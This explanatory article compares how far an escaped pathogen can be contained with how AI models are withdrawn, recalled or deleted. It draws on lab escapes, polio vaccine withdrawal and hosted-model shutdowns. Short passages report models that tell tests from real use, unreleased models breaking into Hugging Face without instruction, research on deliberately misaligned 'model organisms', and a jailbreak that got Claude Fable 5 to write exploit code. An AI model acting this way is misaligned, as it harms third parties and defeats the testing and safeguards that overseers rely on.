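# Irreversibility of pathogen release compared with recall and deletion of AI models

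## What is being compared, and what would it mean to undo a release?

The release of a hazard is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state. Debates about risky research often contrast a virus that escapes from a laboratory, which may spread until no authority can stop it, with an AI model, which a company can turn off if it finds the model dangerous. This difference matters when deciding which experiments to permit and which products to release, because people can take more risks when they can correct their mistakes. How far the contrast holds depends on how escaped viruses behave in practice and on who has copies of the model.

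### Gain-of-function research and its counterpart in AI

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is routine and harmless, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, and the name arose in policy debates rather than in laboratories. In those debates, the term refers only to experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The product of such an experiment is an enhanced pathogen.

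In the spring of 2012, two teams supported by the US National Institutes of Health published the experiments that made the term notorious, one in *Nature* and the other a month later in *Science*. Both teams worked on H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people (about a thousand cases worldwide in two decades) but kills around half of those it infects. Each team genetically altered the virus and showed that the new version could pass between ferrets through the air. Defenders of such work say it shows which viruses could become dangerous, and how, early enough to prepare vaccines and surveillance. Critics answered that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the work was supposed to help prevent, and that the papers might serve as a blueprint for a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, first wanted the exact mutations left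 out, but later recommended publication with some revisions.

Some AI research follows a similar logic. Developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of programming it line by line, and they often cannot predict what it will be able to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after a system is in use. To learn about them sooner, researchers can deliberately train a system to be harmful so that they can study its limits and assess the risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this "gain-of-function research." It warns that such experiments might uncover capabilities much worse than anyone expected and that, as with viruses, the work may be prudent only under strict safety procedures and oversight.

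Researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed a program of this kind in a post called *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that there was hardly any strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model deceiving the people who train it. Much as biologists study fruit flies and mice as model organisms, they build AI models that have a particular fault, then study how the fault arises and whether training can remove it. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, discusses two such projects in *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

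Ordinary safety testing is a weaker parallel, because a tester who asks whether a model already knows how to make a nerve agent adds nothing to the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes such tests from methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, which, unlike the tests, could be "sensitive to share."

People disagree about whether the parallel extends to accidents. *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, a short and openly tentative online comment, questions how a dangerous AI component could leak by accident, since somebody would have to deliberately cut it out of one network and put it into another. Events in the summer of 2026 made that harder to believe. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that also welcomes a July 2026 White House order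 against funding gain-of-function research, former New York City politician Joe Borelli writes of AI's own "lab leaks". In his main example, also from that July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an outside machine learning platform, during a test of their skill at attacking software. Borelli admits that he simplifies, and the models as he describes them acted on somebody else's computers, which is different from getting loose themselves. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so to that extent it was an accident.

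David Manheim objects to the analogy more broadly in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which medicine understands better every year, while AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, politics and much else. Manheim thinks such differences outweigh the similarities, though he allows that careful comparison can be useful. One commenter replied that nobody can add up similarities and differences in general, and that an analogy is good or bad only for the particular point somebody wants to make with it. That seems right, and the point here is whether anyone can undo a release.

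### The contrast in its strongest form

The argument that a biological release cannot be undone dates from the 1970s, when biologists learned to splice DNA from other organisms into bacteria (recombinant DNA). In a New York Times Magazine article, *New Strains of Life—or Death*, the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri argued that because altered bacteria reproduce, a single unnoticed accident could contaminate the whole earth with something that could not be eradicated (Cavalieri, 1976). He quoted Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology: "these structures will escape, and there is no way to recapture them." Cavalieri contrasted this with the pesticide DDT and the food coloring Red Dye No. 2, which would cease to be problems if manufacturers stopped making them, and with polluted air and water, which would gradually recover once people stopped pouring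 waste into them.

The AI half of the comparison came later and seems to have no founding text. It is the common claim that people could always pull the plug, which puts AI models in the same class as DDT, among the hazards that end when their makers stop.

The argument is that a virus in circulation spreads without further help from the laboratory that made it. Every infected person produces new copies without anyone's permission or funding, so no one can stop the spread by withdrawing either. By the time doctors recognize the first cases, the virus may be in several countries. It also mutates, so a vaccine against the strain that escaped may work less well against the strain that is spreading a year later. A model, by contrast, is a file that does nothing until a computer runs it, and that computer has an owner and a power supply. If the only copies are on one company's servers, that company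 can end every use of the model on the same day.

Cavalieri's forecasts are a reason to be careful with the biological half of the comparison. He imagined a technician pouring bacteria that carry cancer genes into a sink. The genes would then pass to ordinary gut bacteria in the sewers and reach people through shellfish. He also thought that the slightest leak from a factory making insulin with engineered *E. coli* would be a major hazard. Recombinant DNA became ubiquitous in the following decades, according to The New Atlantis, and drug companies now make insulin that way without the epidemics he described. A release becomes permanent only if the organism survives and competes outside the laboratory, which the ability to reproduce does not guarantee.

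The comparison is uneven because it matches a virus that has already left the laboratory with an AI model that has not left the company. A virus in a locked freezer is also easy to destroy. The harder comparison is between a virus in circulation and a model whose file is on strangers' computers.

### Withdrawal, rollback, recall and deletion

An AI model's weights, stored in a file, are the learned numbers that are enough to run the model with suitable software and hardware. How much of a release a developer can undo depends largely on where the weights are. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machine.

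Suppose a manufacturer learns that one of its toasters can catch fire. If it tells shops to stop selling the toaster, that is a withdrawal, which protects future customers but does nothing about the toasters already in people's kitchens. If it finds the owners and persuades them to send the toaster back or let someone disable it, that is a recall. Likewise, a developer withdraws an AI model when it stops offering the model or a download, which leaves other people's copies untouched. It recalls the model when it gets those copies back or disables them. News reports and companies often write "recall" when they mean withdrawal, which makes companies seem to have more control over released copies than they do.

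Rollback means replacing a deployed model with an earlier version. Deletion means destroying copies of the weights, and it is complete only when no usable copy remains anywhere, including in backups.

Withdrawing a hosted model achieves most of what a recall would, since users never had the weights. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a withdrawal of this kind. Withdrawing an open-weight model recovers none of the copies people have already downloaded. Recalling those copies would be harder than recalling toasters, because a weights file, unlike a toaster, can be duplicated exactly. A holder can return or erase the original and keep the duplicate, so even a full count of returned copies would not show how many are left.

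### Access, copies and effects

A promise to undo a release can refer to access, copies, or effects. Access is people's ability to obtain or use the hazard. Copies are the viruses or files, wherever they are. Effects are what the hazard has already done to people and property.

In the earlier example of the technician at the sink, the laboratory can lock its doors and burn its stocks once it discovers the mistake, and from then on nobody can get the bacteria there. But the bacteria in the sewer keep multiplying. Even if engineers managed to sterilize the sewer, the people the bacteria had already made ill would still be ill.

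The same three-way distinction applies to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could bar everyone from using the models involved but keep the weights, so the models could later return to service. It could also delete the weights. Neither step would undo the break-in, repair Hugging Face's systems, or make secret again any data that the models had read.

Access can also remain after every copy is gone. If both H5N1 teams had destroyed their altered viruses in 2012, their papers would still have been in libraries. According to The New Atlantis, David Relman, a microbiologist then on the advisory board, and his colleagues initially wanted the mutations left out of the papers because the details would let anyone with the right skills synthesize such a virus.

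### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how much an attempt to undo the release would cost, how long it would take and how likely it is to succeed, and these can differ for access, copies and effects. Even DDT, Cavalieri's example of a hazard that people can stop, shows this. A factory can stop making it in a day, but the air and water return to normal only gradually.

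Suppose that searchers have a probability *p* of finding and disabling any one copy of a hazard, independently of the others. Their chance of getting all *n* copies is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99 percent, they have about a 92 percent chance of getting all of eight copies, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting all of a thousand. An infection that doubles every three days grows from one case to eight in nine days and to about a thousand in thirty, so on these figures a delay of a further three weeks makes failure almost certain.

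This calculation suits files better than epidemics, because health workers can end an outbreak without finding every case. A flu virus lasts only days or weeks in one person, so it has to infect someone else in that time to survive. Epidemiologists describe its ability to spread with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity. If isolation, vaccines or other measures push the actual average below one and keep it there, the outbreak shrinks and eventually ends, even if some cases were missed. A file can sit on a disk in a drawer for years and still run as well as it did on the first day, so a deletion fails if even one copy is forgotten. However, the file does not multiply unless a person or a program copies it.

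Often nobody knows *n*. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu made this point about hazardous biological data in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She wants legitimate researchers to have such data, but objects to anonymous posting on the internet "where no one can track who downloads it." Without a list of recipients, the organizers of a recall would not know whom to contact and could not tell whether it had worked.

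Spread can also begin before anyone knows that there is something to undo. People can pass on an infection before a doctor has identified it. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after deployment. The developer of a hosted model can still act on a late discovery, but an open-weight model will have been downloaded throughout the delay.

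Undoing a release also depends on preparation, and here countries may be better prepared for pathogens than for AI models, contrary to the simple contrast. Manheim observes that countries have mandatory standards for reporting and tracking disease, and that everyone concerned knows which national and international bodies receive the reports. When he wrote, it was unclear what anyone should report about an AI incident, and no body existed to receive the reports. This gap is smaller for a hosted model, because its developer can see the traffic on its own servers. It is largest for weights on other people's machines, where someone would have to notice that a copy was in use before a recall could begin.

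## Can an escaped pathogen be brought back under control?

Health authorities have stopped several laboratory escapes within weeks or months. Their clearest failure was in 1977, when an influenza virus that had been extinct in humans for twenty years came back and circulated for three decades. The outcome depends on the pathogen, how fast people respond and, in the first days, luck.

### How chance can end an outbreak

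Even a virus capable of causing a pandemic sometimes infects one person and goes no further. R0 is an average, so with an R0 of 2, one patient may infect ten people while four others infect nobody. If the first patient is one of those who infect nobody, the outbreak ends there.

Epidemiologists describe this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, *k*. A low *k* means that a few cases cause most of the infections. The usual method comes from *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005), which used contact-tracing data on eight diseases. It found that when models include these differences between people, outbreaks die out more often, but the ones that survive grow more explosively. In the model, as described in *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data*, the expected number of onward infections varies from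 person to person, and the actual number varies by chance around that expectation. Together, the two kinds of variation produce a negative binomial distribution.

Let *q* be the probability that the chain of infections starting from one case eventually dies out. If that case infects *m* people, the chain ends only if all *m* of the new chains end, which has probability *qᵐ*. Averaging over the possible values of *m* gives

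*q* = (1 + R0(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*)

The value *q* = 1 always solves this equation. When R0 is above one, a smaller solution also exists, and it is the probability that the outbreak dies out. When R0 is one or less, no smaller solution exists, so every outbreak eventually ends.

If R0 = 2 and *k* = 1, the equation reduces to 2*q*² − 3*q* + 1 = 0, which gives *q* = 0.5. An escape that infects one person then has an even chance of dying out without any response. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* cites an estimate of *k* = 0.16 for SARS from Lloyd-Smith and colleagues. With that value and the same R0, *q* rises to about 0.84. Each infected person still infects two others on average, but about two-thirds infect nobody, compared with one-third when *k* is 1.

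If several people are already infected, the outbreak ends only if every one of their chains of transmission ends. If *q* is the probability that one person's chain ends, the probability for *n* independent cases is *qⁿ*, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

| People currently infected | Chance that all chains die out, *k* = 1 | Chance that all chains die out, *k* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% |
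| 5 | 3% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 3% |

An escaped pathogen can often be contained at first, but not for long. For influenza, about three days pass between one infection and the next in the chain. With an R0 of 2, an outbreak that survives its first few cases could reach ten simultaneous infections within about ten days.

A high *q* gives little protection against repeated introductions, as COVID-19 shows. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* applied the same kind of model to the early outbreaks and estimated *k* at about 0.1. With that *k* and an R0 of 2.5, the chain of infections started by one traveler has roughly an 86 percent chance of dying out. With twenty infected travelers, the chance that all of their chains die out is about 5 percent.

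Control measures make an outbreak more likely to die out even when each case still infects more than one other person on average. Suppose ten people are infected and isolating patients cuts the average number of onward infections per case from 2 to 1.2. The chance that the outbreak dies out then rises from 17 to about 61 percent if *k* is 0.16, and from 0.1 to about 16 percent if *k* is 1. The same measures would achieve much less if a hundred people were infected.

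The formula assumes that there are always plenty of people left to infect, which is reasonable for a new pathogen. It also assumes that each chain of transmission runs independently, which is less reasonable because the earliest cases tend to be colleagues and relatives who share many of their contacts.

### A simulated escape of pandemic influenza

The dispute over the 2012 H5N1 experiments led Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) to study a laboratory escape in much more detail. For *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, they used European census data to simulate individual people in households, schools and workplaces. Each simulation started with one infected worker at a laboratory in the Netherlands, and they ran 1,000 simulations for each set of assumptions. They tried values of R0 from 1.1 to 2.5. For comparison, they cite estimates of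 1.2 to 1.6 for the 2009 influenza pandemic and 1.8 or higher for the 1918 pandemic.

In the simulated response, the authorities isolate the laboratory and quarantine the households of its workers. They trace the contacts of each case and quarantine the households of anyone they find infected. They also close 90 percent of schools within 30 kilometers for three weeks. In the main scenario, they detect 60 percent of infected close contacts and start these measures three days after the first warning. The researchers counted an outbreak as contained if the virus disappeared within five months and caused fewer than 1,000 cases.

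With no response, the chance of an outbreak rose from about 25 percent at an R0 of 1.1 to more than 80 percent when R0 was above 2. The upper figure is close to what the formula gives for a very large *k*, when everyone is about equally infectious. With the response in place, the chance of an outbreak stayed below 10 percent when R0 was under 1.5. Most contained outbreaks were tiny, with a median of three infections. The most demanding one at an R0 of 1.5 required the authorities to trace 58 cases and isolate about 500 people.

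When containment failed at these low values of R0, it was mainly because nobody had noticed the escape. This could happen if the virus passed to a stranger and the authorities never became aware of the infected worker or the people around them. When R0 was above 1.5, up to 5 percent of escapes went undetected in this way in the main scenario. The figure rose to as much as 15 percent if the chance of identifying an infected contact was 40 percent instead of 60. An undetected epidemic with an R0 of 1.5 infected about half the population on average.

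The higher R0 was, the less time the authorities had to respond. At an R0 of 1.2, containment was very likely even after a delay of up to 30 days if they found more than 60 percent of infected close contacts. At 1.5, they had about ten days and needed to find more than 80 percent. For more transmissible viruses, containment was feasible only if they acted within three to five days and found more than 60 percent. When R0 was below 1.5, an escape in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to cause an outbreak than one in London.

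Some of these assumptions are generous. The simulated authorities watch the area around the laboratory closely and can start tracing contacts almost at once. Merler and colleagues admitted that few places in the world could manage the larger containment efforts they described. On the other hand, they left drugs and vaccines out of the model. They doubted that an effective vaccine would exist for a genetically modified influenza virus, and thought that giving antiviral drugs only to patients and their close contacts would add little to quarantine. They thought giving the drugs to a large part of the local population might help much more, if it could be organized in time.

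### Escapes that people contained

The SARS coronavirus escaped from laboratories several times soon after the 2003 epidemic, which had ended after about 8,000 known cases in more than two dozen countries. In August 2003 a laboratory worker in Singapore caught it. Merler and colleagues, who based their modeled response partly on this case, report that investigators identified 84 contacts, placed 25 of them under home quarantine and closed both laboratories where the patient worked. Nobody else became infected. A researcher in Taiwan fell ill that December, also without infecting others.

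SARS spread further after the escape in Beijing in the spring of 2004. Nine people fell ill and one died before isolation and quarantine ended the outbreak. Merler and colleagues mention a second SARS investigation in which officials traced 1,000 people and found no onward infections, but they cite an early bulletin on Beijing, issued while more cases were still being investigated. *Preparation for the next pandemic*, a later review, describes laboratory infections in 2004 that spread to hospitals and the community, which is correct for Beijing.

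R0 alone is a poor guide to whether people can contain an escaped pathogen. SARS had an R0 of 2 to 3, well above the level at which containment became doubtful in the influenza simulations. It was easier to stop than influenza because people without symptoms hardly ever passed it on, whereas they may account for up to half of influenza infections. The low *k* of SARS also helped. Its incubation period could last up to ten days, compared with one or two for influenza, so investigators had more time to find a patient's contacts before they became ill.

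Smallpox also escaped after its natural spread had ended. In 1978 it infected Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham Medical School in England, which had a smallpox laboratory. She died, and her mother caught a mild case and survived. *Preparation for the next pandemic* attributes the escape to a poorly maintained service duct, though the exact route is still disputed. Health officials quarantined and vaccinated the contacts, and the virus spread no further. They already had a vaccine that worked even when given shortly after exposure. Such a vaccine might not exist for a newly enhanced pathogen.

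The virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle, pigs and sheep escaped in August 2007 from the Pirbright site in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine company both handled it. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from a faulty drain and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil toward a farm. The outbreak reached eight farms before it ended that autumn. Veterinarians contained it by killing the herds, which is not an option against a human disease, and by banning the movement of livestock.

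A large accident can also end by itself if the pathogen does not spread between people. In 2019 a biopharmaceutical plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas and infected at least 10,000 residents, according to *Preparation for the next pandemic*. *Brucella* very rarely passes between people, so stopping the leak was enough to stop the spread.

In 2005 health authorities recalled a virus that was still in its vials. The College of American Pathologists had mistakenly sent live H2N2 influenza, the subtype that caused the 1957 pandemic, to laboratories that used the samples to test their own accuracy. The samples went to 18 countries, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. H2N2 had not circulated since 1968, so nobody born later had immunity to it. On April 13 the US Centers for Disease Control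 and Prevention (CDC) and the World Health Organization (WHO) told the recipients to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed. This kind of recall can work because the sender has a list of recipients and the recipients have good reason to cooperate.

These successes may make containment look easier than it is, because investigators can study only the escapes that somebody recognizes. A virus that spreads widely before anyone suspects a laboratory may be recorded as a natural outbreak. American records from 2004 to 2010 include 639 reports of possible releases and 11 infections among laboratory workers, none of which spread to anyone else. But many of the pathogens that American law regulates most closely, such as anthrax, hardly spread between people, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen if an influenza virus that had been made more transmissible escaped.

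### The influenza virus that returned in 1977

The H1N1 subtype of influenza stopped infecting people in 1957. Laboratories in northeastern China isolated it again in May and June 1977, and by November it had reached the Soviet Union, after which it spread around the world. Most of the patients were in their early twenties or younger, because older people had been exposed to the virus before it disappeared. Official reporting was slow. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* dates the Soviet report to the WHO to September 1977, while *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* dates it to December. China did not report the virus until May 1978, a year after the first isolations.

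The genes of the 1977 virus were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses constantly mutate as they spread, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years would have been quite different. The obvious explanation is that somebody had kept it in a freezer. Researchers estimate from the small genetic differences that it had been spreading for about a year before anyone detected it, which makes it hard to establish where it came from.

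How the 1950 H1N1 virus left the freezer is disputed. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the release to an accident during laboratory work, while *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* allows for either a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial. Many of the samples from 1977 grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait researchers deliberately give to weakened viruses for live vaccines. In April 1976, WHO experts also urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, after hearing that several investigators outside Western Europe planned to develop and test them. This circumstantial evidence makes a vaccine trial plausible but does not show that one took place with the 1950 virus.

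The distinction matters for laboratory safety because researchers in a vaccine trial would have given the virus to many people on purpose, so better filters and locks would not have prevented the pandemic. A trial would also have started many chains of infection at once, leaving almost no chance that they would all die out. But the distinction does not change the conclusion about reversibility, because under either explanation a stored virus got into the population and nobody got it out again.

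The 1977 strain and its descendants caused seasonal influenza for about 32 years. They stopped circulating in 2009 because a new H1N1 virus from pigs displaced them, not because of a public health campaign. The 1977 pandemic was mild by the standards of influenza, although estimates of the deaths vary widely. Governments would presumably have tried harder to stop a more lethal strain, but the 1977 strain had already crossed several borders by the time anyone could compare its genes with those of older viruses.

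### The attempt to recall type 2 polio vaccine virus

In 2016 health authorities tried to remove from the whole world, on a fixed schedule, a live virus that they had been giving to children in a vaccine. Oral polio vaccine contains weakened polioviruses that multiply in a child's gut and can spread to other people. Usually this is harmless or even useful, since it spreads immunity. But where many children are unprotected, the vaccine virus can keep circulating, lose the mutations that weakened it and start to paralyze people. Epidemiologists call the result a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

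The standard vaccine covered all three types of poliovirus. Nobody had found the natural type 2 virus since 1999, and an official commission certified its eradication in 2015. The vaccine was the only remaining source of type 2 polio. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015), published the year before the change, reported that type 2 caused more than 97 percent of the 686 cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine-derived viruses since 2006.

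The plan came from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the WHO, UNICEF and the CDC. During two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories were to replace the three-part vaccine with one that lacked type 2, a change called "the switch." Health workers would collect and destroy the leftover vials, and monitors would visit every vaccine store and a tenth of the highest-risk clinics. Children would also receive at least one injection of killed virus, which protects against paralysis and cannot spread. The GPEI stockpiled 519 million doses of live type 2 vaccine in case of outbreaks.

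In the terms used for AI models, ending the vaccine's use was a withdrawal and collecting the vials was a recall. Neither could reach the viruses already multiplying in children, which would have to die out on their own or be stopped by sufficient immunity. Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020) write in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* that planners expected about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer after that, with the number forecast to be near zero by the fourth year.

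At first the plan seemed to be working. GPEI's *Study shows “the switch” was a success* presented it as a major achievement, and only four countries had type 2 outbreaks in the first two years. Then the program lost control of the virus. Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth, by which time they had appeared in 24 countries.

The GPEI commissioned two outside polio experts to evaluate the switch. The official evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), came out in September 2024 and concluded that "the switch was a failure." In eight years the type 2 virus had infected or reinfected 53 countries and paralyzed more than 3,300 children, and the GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks. From January 2010 to April 2016, before the switch, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries.

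Molodecky and Sutter describe this as a tenfold increase, but the earlier period was somewhat shorter, so the yearly rate rose about eightfold. The comparison also omits a benefit of the switch. The old vaccine directly paralyzed 200 to 400 children a year, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 percent of such cases to the type 2 component. On those figures, removing that component would have spared at most about 1,200 children over eight years, well below the number the outbreaks paralyzed.

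According to the evaluation, the program failed mainly because it could not end outbreaks once they had started. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their first outbreaks with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not, and the virus spread from there to their neighbors. Molodecky and Sutter think the result worldwide would have been very different if those two countries had also succeeded at the start, when many people still had some immunity from the old vaccine. Instead, immunity declined as children were born who had never received type 2 vaccine, and responses were often late. In the fourth year, 44 percent of detections came more than three months before the next vaccination campaign in the area.

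The best tool for stopping a type 2 outbreak was live type 2 vaccine, so health workers had to release more of the virus they were trying to eliminate. Of the 26 separate vaccine-derived type 2 strains that investigators found in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after the switch, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. A more genetically stable vaccine, in use since 2021, has reduced this problem but not ended it. By May 2024, that vaccine had given rise to at least 15 new strains, which had caused 94 cases.

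Investigators disagreed somewhat about how much the leftover vials mattered. In a draft annex from April 2024, GPEI (2024) listed the failure to destroy them within three months as "KEY to overall failure" and said they had likely started several outbreaks. The final evaluation was more cautious. Most countries had checked fewer than 30 percent of their local health facilities, and monitors found many vials where they looked. But nearly all the new outbreaks began where health workers had recently used type 2 vaccine on purpose. The likely exception was a 2019 outbreak in Pakistan, which may have started with an old vial. It lasted two years, spread to Afghanistan and, together with related outbreaks, caused more than 500 cases. So a few missed vials can undo a recall, even though most of the damage came from viruses already spreading.

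Type 2 polio is particularly hard to track because only about one infection in 2,000 causes paralysis. The 3,300 known cases therefore imply more than six million infections, nearly all of which can be detected only by testing sewage or stool. By the time a paralyzed child reaches a doctor, the virus may have infected a few thousand other people.

The GPEI could not easily reverse the switch either. It had imposed strict rules on handling type 2 virus to prevent accidental releases, and manufacturers had stopped producing the bulk vaccine. When outbreaks used up the stockpile faster than expected, no one could quickly make more or bring back the old three-part vaccine. For the next withdrawal, of types 1 and 3, Molodecky and Sutter recommend continuing to make the vaccines and possibly proceeding region by region, so that the program can still change course.

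In its reply to the evaluation, the GPEI acknowledged shortcomings but noted that type 2 cases had fallen by about 60 percent from their 2020 peak to 2023. But the virus was still circulating ten years after the switch. Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* reports 133 detections of vaccine-derived type 2 virus in the WHO's African region between January and July 2026, though five countries there had ended their outbreaks. In Malawi, health officials found the virus in sewage early that year and responded with a campaign of 1.7 million doses, according to The Independent's *Malawi vaccinates a new generation of children against polio*.

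Polio is in some ways a harder case than a laboratory escape. Health workers had given the type 2 virus to very many children over decades, so it was already widespread when the recall began, and it persisted mainly in places with weak health systems. But the GPEI had advantages that nobody would have after an accident. It had years to prepare, knew the virus well, had effective vaccines and chose the starting date.

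### What it took to eradicate smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. The WHO's member states adopted the goal in 1959 but made slow progress until an intensified program began in 1967, when smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Searches for hidden cases continued for two more years, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The intensified program cost about $300 million, not adjusted for inflation, and depended on health workers in dozens of countries, who in some places searched for patients house by house.

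Smallpox has been eradicated, so a widespread human virus can in principle be brought back under control, though laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold stocks of smallpox. But smallpox was unusually suited to eradication. Although it was more contagious than influenza, with an R0 of 5 to 10, it caused a rash that anyone could recognize, and people without symptoms rarely passed it on. It had no animal host, and one dose of vaccine gave years of protection. Vaccinators could therefore find each patient and vaccinate the people around them. They would have few of these advantages against an enhanced influenza virus. Many carriers would have no symptoms, the virus could survive in birds or pigs, and it would probably change enough over a few years to require new vaccines.

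## How does a developer withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls?

A developer withdraws a hosted model by changing how its servers handle incoming requests. Because users hold no copies, a company can complete the withdrawal in a day, whereas the polio program was still finding type 2 virus ten years after the vaccine switch. In practice, it has been harder to notice that a model should be withdrawn, and to keep it withdrawn when its users protest.

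### How the servers stop serving a model

Suppose a bank's software sends letters through an API (application programming interface) to a hosted model, which summarizes them. Each request contains the letter, a secret key that identifies the bank as a customer, and the name of a model version, such as "gemini-2.5-pro." The provider's servers check the key, look up the name and pass the letter to machines that have that model's weights loaded. In a chat app, the provider's software may choose the version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a component called a router read each query and chose which of two models would answer it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

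The provider can revoke the bank's key, which shuts out only the bank. To stop everyone, it can refuse all requests that name the model, and the bank's software then gets an error message instead of a summary. It can also keep accepting the name but pass the letter to a different model. Google announced that it would do this with two older models. From December 1, 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and be billed at that model's price, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026). The bank's software would probably keep running, but the summaries might get better or worse without anyone at the bank knowing why.

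Other companies may also have to withdraw the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for them. A model can therefore remain available elsewhere after its developer has stopped offering it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned the law firm's clients that an outside provider might keep sending their requests to a suspended model unless the clients intervened. It advised them to search their own systems for alternative names and automatic fallbacks that still pointed to the model.

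Sometimes a company withdraws a model from one product and keeps it in another. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but continued to offer it through the API. TecAdmin lists January 2027 as the API removal date for the remaining text versions of GPT-4o.

Removing a model completely is the most drastic of a wide range of measures. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts methods that security teams use against computer intrusions. A developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones, limit the number of requests, filter the answers, or forbid particular uses. To shut the model down, it can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, or destroy the model's files. The milder measures are useful because a developer can apply them on weaker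 evidence. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company limits how often most customers can use a model but exempts the emergency services.

All of these measures except deleting the files leave the weights in place. The developer can load them again at any time, which is useful if the withdrawal was a mistake. But thieves could still steal the weights, and future managers could put the model back on sale. Even if the developer deleted the weights, outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

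Withdrawal also does nothing about what users have already obtained from a model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that has helped someone design a pathogen. If the design has circulated widely, restricting the model may stop others from obtaining new designs but does not contain the first incident.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos was better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using this ability. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers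 and block those that look dangerous.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

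Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the US order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A developer can restrict a particular group only if it already knows who belongs to it. Otherwise it also has to shut out many people the restriction was not meant for.

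The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behavior. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, one that would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

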